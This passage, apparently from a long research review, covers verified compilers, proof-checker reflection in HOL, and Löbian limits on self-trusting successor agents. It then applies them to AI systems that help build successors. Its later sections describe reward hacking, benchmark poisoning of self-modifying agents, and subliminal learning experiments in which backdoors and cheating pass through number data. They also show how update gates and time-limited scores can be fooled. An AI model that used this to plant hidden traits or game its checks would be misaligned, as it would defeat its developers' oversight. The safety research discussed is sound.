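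Carneiro responds by making the part that people must trust as small as possible. Metamath Zero is only a checker, with a simple first-order logic and no tools for finding proofs. People write proofs in a separate program, MM1, and bugs in MM1 don't put the result at risk because Metamath Zero checks its output. The *Metamath Zero* paper reports that the checker verified the main library of Metamath, an older system, in less than 200 milliseconds, which makes it easy to repeat a check on several machines.

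As of 2022, Metamath Zero's machine code had not yet been verified. Abrahamsson reported that the project had formalized its own rules and the x86-64 processor, but had not connected the rules to the checker's machine code, and that the checker people were using was unverified. The project also had no formal account of what its statements mean, so even a finished proof would show that the checker follows its rules, but not that those rules prove only true statements.

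### Which of the loops are closed

HOL4, CakeML and Candle nearly form a circle. HOL4 was used to verify both the CakeML compiler and Candle, and the CakeML compiler produces Candle's machine code. To complete the circle, Candle would have to check the proofs about CakeML and about itself, and people would then no longer have to rely on HOL4.

The main obstacle to having Candle check its own correctness proof, which was done in HOL4, is the size of the proofs from bootstrapping the compiler. HOL4 and Candle use different sets of rules, because Candle implements HOL Light's, but Kumar and colleagues explain that proofs can be translated between them. Abrahamsson has also used Candle's kernel to build a verified checker for OpenTheory, a format in which HOL4 can export proofs. If Candle checked the proof, HOL4 would no longer need to be trusted, but Carneiro's objection would then apply to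 Candle. The assumption about an infinite set would also remain, because Candle, like HOL4, cannot prove HOL consistent.

Milawa bootstrapped itself in the sense that each checker verified the next. But the evidence that Level 1 is sound came from HOL4, which has a stronger logic.

Milawa's method also works only because all eleven levels can prove the same formulas, given enough time and memory. If a twelfth level had an axiom that the others could not prove, it would accept formulas that have no Level 1 proof. The fidelity claim would then be false, and someone would need a different reason to trust the new checker.

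## Systems that must replace their own verifier

Milawa's method of replacing its proof checker fails if the new checker has extra axioms, or if successors may choose how to judge later versions. The system then needs some form of reflection principle, which lets it infer "this is true" from "this is provable".

Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* uses the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. A cautious design never changes the replacement mechanism. Each update must come with a proof that it protects the file until the next replacement, and the system checks that the update has the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker. The designers then need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are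 true.

A more flexible design lets an update change the replacement mechanism if it comes with a proof that the updated system, including the new mechanism, is safe. The original system's safety then depends on which proofs its successors will accept, and their safety depends on which proofs later successors will accept. The designers need a reflection principle that works at every step.

### A copy of HOL inside HOL

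Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, where Kumar and colleagues had already defined the formulas, rules and models of higher-order logic (HOL). They call this copy inner HOL (the object logic) and the logic they use to reason about it outer HOL (the meta-logic). If φ is a statement in outer HOL, we write "φ" for its copy in inner HOL. The copy is data, a tree of symbols that a proof checker can process.

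They wanted to show that if inner HOL proves "φ", then φ. Kumar and colleagues had proved a soundness theorem, which states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. This does not suffice, because a model interprets symbols as sets, and the theorem does not connect those sets with the numbers and functions of outer HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar made the connection with a function, `to_inner`, that assigns to each object of outer HOL a set in the model. For a term such as x + 1, their software proves a certificate theorem:

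```
the set that the model assigns to "x + 1"  =  to_inner(x + 1)
```

The software starts with the smallest parts of a term and combines their certificates, much like the tool that translated the CakeML compiler from HOL into CakeML. If the term contains something a user has defined, the software repeats the definition in inner HOL and adjusts the model so that the copy has the right meaning. When the term is a whole statement φ, the two results fit together:

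```
inner HOL proves "φ"       →   "φ" is true in the model     (soundness)
"φ" is true in the model   →   φ                            (certificate)
```

Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of reliable AI. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the result, the most important difficulty that was not obvious from earlier theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one constant apply to many types. For example, a function that reverses lists works on lists of numbers and on lists of truth values, and the model needs a separate set for each use. `to_inner` therefore tags every set with its type to distinguish them. The software has about 1,800 lines, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

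### The assumption that pays for it

The model has to fit inside some type of outer HOL, which Fallenstein and Kumar call µ. HOL cannot prove that any type is large enough, so they assume that µ is strongly inaccessible. An infinite set X is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- X is uncountable, so it has more members than there are natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than X, then the set of all its subsets is also smaller than X.
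- If we combine fewer sets than X has members, and each of them is smaller than X, the result is smaller than X.

A strongly inaccessible set cannot be built from below by forming sets of subsets or by combining smaller sets. The claim that one exists is a large-cardinal axiom, meaning an axiom that asserts the existence of a very large set. Standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove this claim, because a strongly inaccessible set provides a model of set theory itself. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a model of HOL requires less, but they chose this axiom because set theorists have long studied it, which makes it easier to judge than a custom-made one.

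With this assumption, HOL4 can prove the following for any property P(t, v) of two numbers, as long as its definition does not involve µ:

If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, then for every v such that HOL proves "P(t, v) for every t", P(t, v) holds for every t.

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a simple test case in which P(t, v) means v ≠ t + 1. The claim that P(t, v) holds for every t is true when v is 0 but false when v is 1, because it fails at t = 0. The theorem covers both cases, and for v = 1 it implies that HOL does not prove the false claim. The large-cardinal assumption removes the limit that Löb's theorem sets for HOL alone.

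### Why the assumption cannot be used again inside

Suppose the operating system uses this theorem to approve an update that will approve later updates in the same way. The proof that the update is safe must then also use the large-cardinal assumption. But the theorem applies only to proofs from HOL's ordinary axioms, which do not include that assumption.

We can't move the assumption into the statement and ask for an ordinary HOL proof of "if µ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". The model has to hold a copy of every type that the statement mentions, including µ, so µ would have to be smaller than itself.

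Choosing a different type, ν, for the inner assumption avoids this contradiction. The proof in inner HOL can then assume that ν is strongly inaccessible. But the proof in outer HOL needs a stronger assumption: ν and µ must both be strongly inaccessible, and µ must be larger than ν.

A better encoding would not help, because by Gödel's second theorem the outer system must always assume more than the inner one.

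### Descending trust

The construction still works any finite number of times. Let T₀ be HOL, and let Tₙ be HOL with the extra assumption that there are n strongly inaccessible sets, each larger than the one before. Each theory can then prove the reflection principle for the theory below it. Kumar and Fallenstein call this arrangement descending trust. With □ₙφ for "Tₙ proves φ", it looks like this:

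```
T₁₀₀  proves   □₉₉ φ → φ
T₉₉   proves   □₉₈ φ → φ
 ...
T₁    proves   □₀ φ → φ
```

In an example with three generations of an agent, A, B and C use the theories T₂, T₁ and T₀ respectively. Each takes an action only after proving in its own theory that the action and everything it leads to are safe.

1. A wants to build B. From B's code, A can see that B acts only on safety proofs in T₁. T₂ proves that whatever T₁ proves is true, so A can conclude that all of B's actions will be safe, including any decision to build C.
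2. B wants to build C, which acts only on safety proofs in T₀. T₁ proves that whatever T₀ proves is true, so B can approve C.
3. C wants to build a copy of itself. It would have to prove in T₀ that whatever T₀ proves is true, and it can't.

C can still act, and it can approve a successor if it can prove directly how that successor will behave, but it cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will act only on proofs. The designers must decide at the start how many times agents may use this argument, and every generation reasons in a weaker logic than its parent.

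A natural response is to start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, as one of Open Philanthropy's own advisers suggested in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the charitable funder compiled while considering a grant to MIRI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied for MIRI that finite self-trust helps in a sense but does not address the underlying problem. MIRI's researchers wanted to know why the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and they did not plan to run such agents.

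The adviser's suggestion looks to me like sound engineering. An agent uses up a level only when it replaces its verifier with another that it trusts because of its proofs, and ordinary claims about files and programs rarely depend on inaccessible sets. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the theorem prover Nuprl already had a comparable rule. Each use of reflection carries a level number and may rely only on proofs that use reflection at lower levels. But Soares is right that a large starting number does not explain how an agent could trust a successor as much as it trusts itself.

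### Model polymorphism

The other partial answer, model polymorphism, replaces the fixed number of large sets with a variable. A successor's safety proof has to work for every value of the variable, so no generation has a particular number built into it.

Fallenstein and Kumar write LCA for the large-cardinal assumption. Roughly, LCA(t) asserts a series of t strongly inaccessible sets, each larger than the one before. Safe(t, v) means that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The operating system may install v only if someone supplies a proof in ordinary HOL of this statement:

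```
for every t:   LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)
```

The reflection library proves a theorem about every such v:

```
if HOL proves   "for every t:  LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)"
then             for every t:  LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)
```

The conclusion requires one more large set than the inner proof, as Gödel's theorem implies. This is cancelled out because the number of updates also changes by one: a system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely until someone replaces it and everything it may install is safe for t updates.

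Suppose v₀ installs v₁, and v₁ installs v₂. Suppose also that each system behaves safely until it is replaced, and that each applies the same update rule. We want to know whether v₀ is safe for two updates.

| System | What reflection shows about its successor | What follows for the system |
|---|---|---|
| v₂ | Not needed for zero updates | LCA(0) → Safe(0, v₂) |
| v₁ | LCA(1) → Safe(0, v₂) | LCA(1) → Safe(1, v₁) |
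| v₀ | LCA(2) → Safe(1, v₁) | LCA(2) → Safe(2, v₀) |

The middle column shows only the successor in the example, but the theorem covers every system the rule would admit. The designers can therefore verify v₀ before anyone has written v₁.

The numbers go down here too, but only because we chose to look two updates ahead. The same reasoning works for any t, so the designers can prove "for every t: LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)". This is the kind of statement v₀ requires about v₁. If v₁ keeps the same rule, the same argument proves the statement about v₁, and again about v₂. All the systems use the same logic, and v₂, unlike agent C, has not run out of levels and can install a v₃.

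Kumar and Fallenstein also give a version that counts time steps, with a parameter κ that is greater than 0:

```
T proves   for every n:  □ φ(n)  →  φ(n) with κ − 1 in place of κ
```

Here □ means provability in T itself. At time t, a parent agent must show that an action is safe up to time t + κ. Its successor, one step later, will act only on a proof of safety up to t + 1 + κ. The parent can believe that proof only after replacing κ with κ − 1, which gives safety up to t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, as the parent had to show.

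### What model polymorphism costs

Each system in the line has to assume LCA(t), for each t, to prove that it will be safe for any number of updates, and people outside the system have to accept that assumption for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar say the assumption would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a set so large that it has as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible set, though set theorists do it fairly often. If this stronger assumption led to a contradiction, the proof would give no reason to trust the operating system, even though the safety claim is only about a file.

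The goal must also be one that, if violated, is violated after some definite number of updates. Safety is such a goal, but "press the button eventually" is not, because the button could always be pressed later. Unlimited trust in successors can defeat this second kind of goal, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes as the procrastination paradox. An agent might reason each day that its future self will make sure the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button. However, an agent with too little self-trust cannot approve even simple changes to itself.

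Fallenstein and Kumar suggested using their library to build an extensible version of HOL. It would require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, rather than the fidelity proof Milawa requires, which would in principle allow new axioms. They left this as future work.

An outside expert who reviewed the paper for Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier system that could support arbitrarily many levels of such reasoning in a general-purpose theorem prover. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program.

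### The attempt to build an agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to apply it. They planned to build a small agent that could change itself into a provably safe agent of the same design. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk, recommended the project for a $36,750 grant.

The agent would operate in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. A robot's program is part of this world, so on each turn the robot chooses both a command and the program it will run next. One possible safety goal was to keep a particular robot from being destroyed.

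Their agent uses the suggester-verifier design. On each turn, as Kumar and Fallenstein describe it, the agent follows four steps:

1. It runs a default program, which returns a command and a next program.
2. It gives these to the suggester, along with what the robot observes. The suggester, which may be complex and untrustworthy, returns an alternative command and next program, with a theorem about them.
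3. The verifier checks that the theorem has the right form. It must state that the alternative leads to a result at least as good as the default, according to a fixed measure of utility.
4. The agent uses the alternative if the check succeeds, and the default if it does not.

The guarantee is only that a suggestion is no worse than the default, so the designers have to supply a default that is already safe.

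The theorem in step 3 compares the outcomes of two choices, only one of which the robot will make. To handle this, Kumar and Fallenstein defined Botworld states with a hole where the robot's choice belongs, and a function that fills the hole with a proposed choice and computes the next state. They formalised these rules in HOL, with robots that run CakeML programs, and designed the suggester-verifier agent.

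By early 2017, the proof that the agent's design was correct was only partly complete. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, which the agent would use to check theorems, were also unfinished.

One of the two main technical problems was how to run the suggester. The agent needs to run programs it receives as data, but CakeML had no verified way to do this at the time. Kumar and Fallenstein instead inserted the suggester's code into the agent's own program.

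The other problem was that reflection was slow. To state its theorem, the suggester needs definitions of Botworld, the utility measure and the machinery of model polymorphism, all inside Candle's logic. The time the 2015 library took grew faster than linearly with the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had started on another library that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms, which they considered partial progress.

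Kumar still thought the agent was possible, but with more effort than he had expected. He estimated that it would take 4 more person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the software it depended on. Even this was a toy case, since a grid of simple robots is far easier to describe in logic than most environments.

### What became of the project

In September 2016, Soares said progress was slow because HOL itself needed further development. According to the 2017 slides, the original goal was what the project proposed, and the "eventual project" was to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from achieving it. The slides mention code on GitHub and a draft report online, but there seems to be no published paper based on the draft and no published account of a finished agent. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Kumar, 2016), a page on the funder's website, lists two workshops and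 no publications.

Other work has since supplied two of the missing parts, a verified Candle and CakeML's Eval primitive. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) describes the work on Eval, in which Kumar took part. With Eval, a new agent might not need splicing. The overhead of reflection and the unfinished proof about the agent remain, and Kumar's 2017 estimate is too old to show how much work they would take now.

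### New work on replaceable gates

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a system in which a program can change the interpreter that runs it, but only if the change passes a gate. Each gate's rules can change too, but only if the change passes the gate one level up. In Amin's example, a proposed change makes applying a number to other numbers multiply them all, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that everything that worked before, such as `(+ 1 2)`, still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer.

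Like Milawa's, this requirement allows a change to add to the old behaviour but not contradict it. The theorem prover Lean checks the proofs, and its kernel stays fixed and trusted. The system can therefore change its criteria for accepting updates without having to prove its own logic sound. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

The developer emberian continues Kumar and Fallenstein's work more directly in *svenvs*, a code repository self-published in 2026 that has had no formal review. It describes a gate that uses Candle to approve changes, including changes to the proof checker. emberian claims that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to strengthening a verifier's logic but not to optimising the verifier. Milawa and the fast calculator in Candle already support the claim about optimisation. For a stronger logic, the repository assumes the necessary reflection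 principle, under the name `loeb_reflection`, because emberian says that deriving it from the 2015 library would take too much computing time and memory. Anyone with HOL4 can recheck the core proofs, and an automatic test does so after every change to the code. The test also checks that no proof uses `cheat`, a HOL4 command that accepts a claim without proof. It leaves out the parts that use the real CakeML and Candle, which need a much larger installation. emberian also says that nobody has run a live replacement of the kernel. A successful check shows that the theorems follow from the repository's definitions and stated assumptions, but readers still have to judge whether those definitions describe a safe system.

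## What carries over to AI systems that help build their successors

People wrote every compiler and proof checker discussed so far, or at least the text from which a machine built it. To make a large language model, developers instead write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and performs further tasks. The weights correspond roughly to a compiler's binary, but no source text explains what each one is for.

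| What the defences use | Compiler | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | Definitions of the source language and of machine code | Goals in ordinary language, and test scores |
| A readable source | The compiler's source code | Readable training code, but more training data than anyone can read |
| Repeatable builds | The same inputs give the same bytes | Two runs of one recipe usually give different weights |
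| An independent way to make the same object | A second compiler, which can lead to an identical binary | A second training run, which gives a different model |
| A certifier that stays fixed | HOL4 and its logic | Benchmarks and reviewers, some of which are models that developers also replace |

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a readable source, repeatable builds and an independent compiler. CakeML's proof uses a specification and a fixed certifier. For model weights, developers have at best a weak substitute for each of these five things. But AI systems also contribute ordinary code to their successors, and all five can be available for code.

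*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes self-improving agents that update the model's weights from those that update the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Updating the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse. A model can therefore influence its successor by writing code and tools that help build it, or by producing data that trains it.

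### Whether specifications are still missing

In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI premature because specifications were unclear, and they wrote "Specifications Needed!" on one of their last slides. Since then, proofs have become much easier to produce.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to prove the correctness of the part of the CertiCoq compiler that rewrites programs so that each intermediate result has a name. Paraskevopoulou guided the assistant but wrote none of the proof, which came to about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a related proof of 5,300 lines. The assistant had an advantage because it used that earlier proof as a template, but the time saved is still large. *CompCert4Lean* (2026)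 describes porting a verified C compiler to the theorem prover Lean in six weeks with coding agents working in parallel.

Both projects started with a good idea of what to prove, because researchers had spent decades defining what it means for a compiled program to behave like its source. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for a successor to serve its developers' goals. The recent work makes proofs easier to produce, but Kumar and Fallenstein's reason for calling them premature still applies.

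Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, comes closer to specifying an AI system. He wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and Claude Code produced a first implementation from it. The new agent then implemented the same specification from scratch. Monperrus compares this with compiler bootstrapping and argues that developers should treat the specification as the lasting product, since an agent can regenerate the code.

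However, his specification is in ordinary language, so a theorem prover cannot use it as it stands. It also describes only the agent's program, and 926 words could not specify the behaviour of the language model that writes the code. A successful second implementation is evidence that the first agent works, but like the compiler bootstrap test, it would not reveal a fault that every generation reproduces.

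Kumar and Fallenstein suggested looking for safety problems that reduce to the correctness of ordinary code. Their example was seL4, an operating-system kernel, where an argument about the system's architecture reduces security to something people can verify. For an AI system, developers might prove, without specifying the model, that it can reach the network only through a particular checking program. The proof would cover only what the model can reach, not whether its advice is good.

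### Compilers written by AI agents

In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* on an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of the model Claude wrote a C compiler from scratch, without active human intervention. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build Linux kernel 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V.

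Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). One point Willison picks out is that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Building Linux is a demanding test, but it can't rule out rare mistakes or a backdoor aimed at some other program. Wheeler's methods apply to this agent-written compiler as they would to one written by people, because its source is text. Compilers like this might also help with diverse double-compiling (DDC), because many more defenders could afford a purpose-built second compiler if agents can write one for $20,000.

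However, the new compiler would not be independent of the one under test if the same model had written or maintained both. A widely used model could have contributed to far more compilers than any one programmer. The tester would also have to consider the Rust compiler that built the new one.

An agent can also produce code that passes its tests for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) looks for reward hacking in Axon, a compiler generated entirely by a coding agent under a developer's supervision. Axon contains verified, checked and unverified code, as well as specification. During development, it was validated only on a small set of benchmarks, so the agent might have tailored it to them. Rinard built a system that looks for defects and has an agent repair them, and found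 no evidence of reward hacking in either the compiler or the repairs.

A kernel checks the proofs for the verified parts, so it doesn't matter who wrote them, but it does matter who wrote the specification. An agent that writes both could weaken the specification to make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Reviewers of such a compiler should therefore read the specification first.

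*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applies Thompson's question to coding agents that generate new versions of themselves. It examines what happens to three self-modifying agents from the literature when someone poisons their benchmarks. Such agents typically keep a change if it improves their score, so whoever controls the benchmark can influence which changes survive. The benchmark therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the model that proposes the changes. Reviewers can at least read changes to an agent's code, but they can't read a model's influence on its successor's weights.

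### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

The basic experiment has four steps:

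1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train the student on the remaining lists, then ask for its favourite animal.

According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, a news-agency report on the study, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Both teacher and student came from GPT-4.1. The researchers also trained students on numbers from teachers with harmful tendencies. Those students encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

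The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, the trained model from which developers make both. A simple calculation suggests why. Let θ be the weights of the base model, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is the small change that gives it the trait. For an input x, let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about Jd. If the student starts at θ and takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, we get:

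```
change in the student's weights  =  η Jᵀ J d
d · (η Jᵀ J d)                   =  η |J d|²  ≥  0
```

The second line means that the step never points away from d, whatever x is, so x can be a list of numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the calculation no longer applies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' theoretical account in similar terms. The calculation gives only a direction, so it doesn't show how strongly a particular trait will transfer.

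Later experiments used more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name. They trained the students only on about 90,000 number sequences and the probabilities the teacher had given to possible next tokens (the small pieces of text a model predicts one at a time). The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names or no name.

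One student trained on the numbers without the probabilities reached 17.0 per cent, but this took 4.5 million sequences and the rate had fallen to 8.5 per cent by the end. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess environment. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

The French backdoor is fairly similar to Thompson's. Someone who read all the training data would find neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But Thompson's infected compiler makes an exact copy of itself, whereas the teachers answered in French 95.5 per cent of the time and their students did so less than a quarter of the time. The experiment covers one generation, so it doesn't show whether a student could pass the backdoor on to its own students.

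Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when these instructions matched those from training and in 12.9 per cent without them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

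Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues' results are still a good reason not to assume the effect is as strong in commercial training, which uses larger and more varied data. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much it matters there.

### Whether a different base model works like a second compiler

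If a trait transfers only between models with the same base, developers could block the transfer by starting the student from an unrelated base. This seems similar to diverse double-compiling (DDC), which also relies on independence from whatever produced the suspect object.

Several experiments support the idea. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between OLMo and Qwen, in either direction, and found that none did. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, but a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control at 9.3.

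Other experiments found weak transfer across model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. Before training, the Llama model never named it in 1,000 answers.

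Tang and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their original training data, or in both:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
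| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal over a matched control. Even in the last row, far more students beat every control than chance would explain, and one gained 61.1 points. The effect therefore does not require a shared base, although a shared base usually makes it much stronger.

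Independence between teacher and student gave less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In one set of 30 pairs of different models, 13 showed more transfer than when the teacher came from the student's own base. This is partly because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text mentions no animals. Transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded those names. According to earlier work they cite, training on ordinary prose can also carry traits across model families.

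A student with a different base corresponds only loosely to DDC's second compiler. In DDC, the tester makes stage2 without running the suspect binary, but the student still learns from the suspect teacher's outputs, and the developers hope that a different base will not respond to whatever is hidden in them. DDC also produces a copy of the compiler people wanted, which they can compare with the suspect one, while changing the base produces a different model that they can't compare in this way.

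Developers could still use the difference as a test by training two students on the same data, one from the teacher's base model and one from another, and investigating any trait that only the first acquires. The test would reveal only traits they thought to measure, and the two students would also differ in many harmless ways.

### Why two honest training runs can differ

In DDC, two untampered build routes produce the same file. Training runs, however, usually start from random weights and take the data in random order, so two untampered runs with different random choices produce different weights and sometimes noticeably different behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues ran the French experiment three times, with a new teacher, data set and student each time, and the students' rates ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent.

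Fixing the random choices may not be enough. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of addition can matter. In the usual 64-bit format:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Chips that add many numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order, which can change how the result is rounded. Each rounding difference is tiny, but every later training step builds on the weights that earlier steps produced.

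Developers could in principle fix the order of every operation too. Training would then be deterministic, and they could apply something like DDC to it by building the training software with two unrelated compilers, running it on different machines and comparing the weights bit for bit. A match would be strong evidence that the weights came from the stated code and data.

They would also need accurate records. Tang and colleagues found that some published versions of Pythia, supposedly made with different starting weights, had used the same ones, so they had to train replacements. Wheeler had a similar problem when he could not reproduce Fedora's compiler. Repeating a large model's training would also cost far more than compiling GCC twice.

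Even if a rebuilt model matched the original exactly, developers would learn less than they would from a matching compiler, because reviewers can read a compiler's source. A reviewer of training data may find only number lists like those that carried the French backdoor, and a perfect rebuild from those lists would reproduce the backdoor too. If an earlier model generated the data, the developers would also have to ask how that model was made, just as live-bootstrap's developers have to account for generated files.

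Comparing behaviour instead of bytes does not require identical weights, but like other testing, it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase.

### What a gate that demands proofs will miss

When developers can't compare a successor with an independent copy, they might require a proof that it is an improvement. Moser and colleagues examine gates that accept an update only if it comes with a certificate that a fixed, sound proof system can check. The best-known design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility.

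Such a gate never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones. Their simplest example gives a program a score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. An update from p to q is an improvement if p scores 0 and q scores 1. The argument goes as follows:

1. A computer can list every update that the gate would accept, by going through all possible certificates.
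2. No computer can list all the real improvements, because that would require recognising every program p that never outputs 1, including those that run forever.
3. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the first list would produce the second, which is impossible.

The result assumes that programs may run for an unlimited time and that the score depends only on their behaviour. In this example, the hard part is judging the old program. If developers already know that p scores 0, a completed run of q that outputs 1 is a valid certificate, and the gate can accept every real improvement on p. For a safety requirement such as "never overwrites this file", the hard part is judging the successor. No computer can list all the programs that meet the requirement, so a sound proof system again fails to certify infinitely many of them.

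This did not stop CakeML's developers, because they needed only one correct compiler and designed it so that they could prove it correct. It may matter more for AI, because training does not select for successors that people can prove things about.

Moser and colleagues also consider ways around their main result, that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Adding randomness does not help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, because a computer could try every sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an attacker to find an update it misjudges, but such an update still exists. The theorems do not cover human reviewers, which leaves open whether people can do better but is not evidence that they will.

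A gate can be both sound and complete if it measures only what programs do within a time limit and considers a limited number of proposals, because it can run them all. But the measured score may rise while real performance falls. For example, suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks just after the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes it solve one more task within the limit but fail another completely. The gate correctly finds that every update raises the measured score, but after five updates the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

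Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose this loss. The advice is relevant to practical self-improving systems today, which have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and external benchmarks, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026).

### Whether the precedents work only because compilers do not reason

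On an optimistic reading, the compiler work shows that people can trust successors without a theory of self-trust. CakeML's compiler and Milawa's proof checker both went through major replacements, and neither project needed a system that could prove its own logic sound. Today's self-improving agents also don't run into the Löbian obstacle in practice, since they mostly accept updates based on test scores.

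The opposing view is that these methods work only because compilers do not reason. People can specify in advance what a compiler's output must do, but they might have to rely on the quality of an AI successor's reasoning, and trying to prove that reasoning sound could bring back the Löbian obstacle.

The opposing view identifies a real difference, but whether a system reasons is not quite the right criterion. Claude Code had to work out a long and difficult proof for Paraskevopoulou, but nobody had to trust how it did so, because people could state the theorem and Rocq's kernel could check the proof. This would also work with a much more capable model, provided that the kernel has no exploitable bug and people understand the theorem.

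This approach could work for much of the software that trains a model. Developers can specify what a compiler, a matrix multiplication routine or a program that removes duplicate documents should do, then check a proof that the program meets the specification, regardless of who wrote the program. The approach is much less suited to choosing the training data or deciding how the successor should behave. A laboratory could prove that every program in its training system is correct and still have no proof of how the resulting model will behave.
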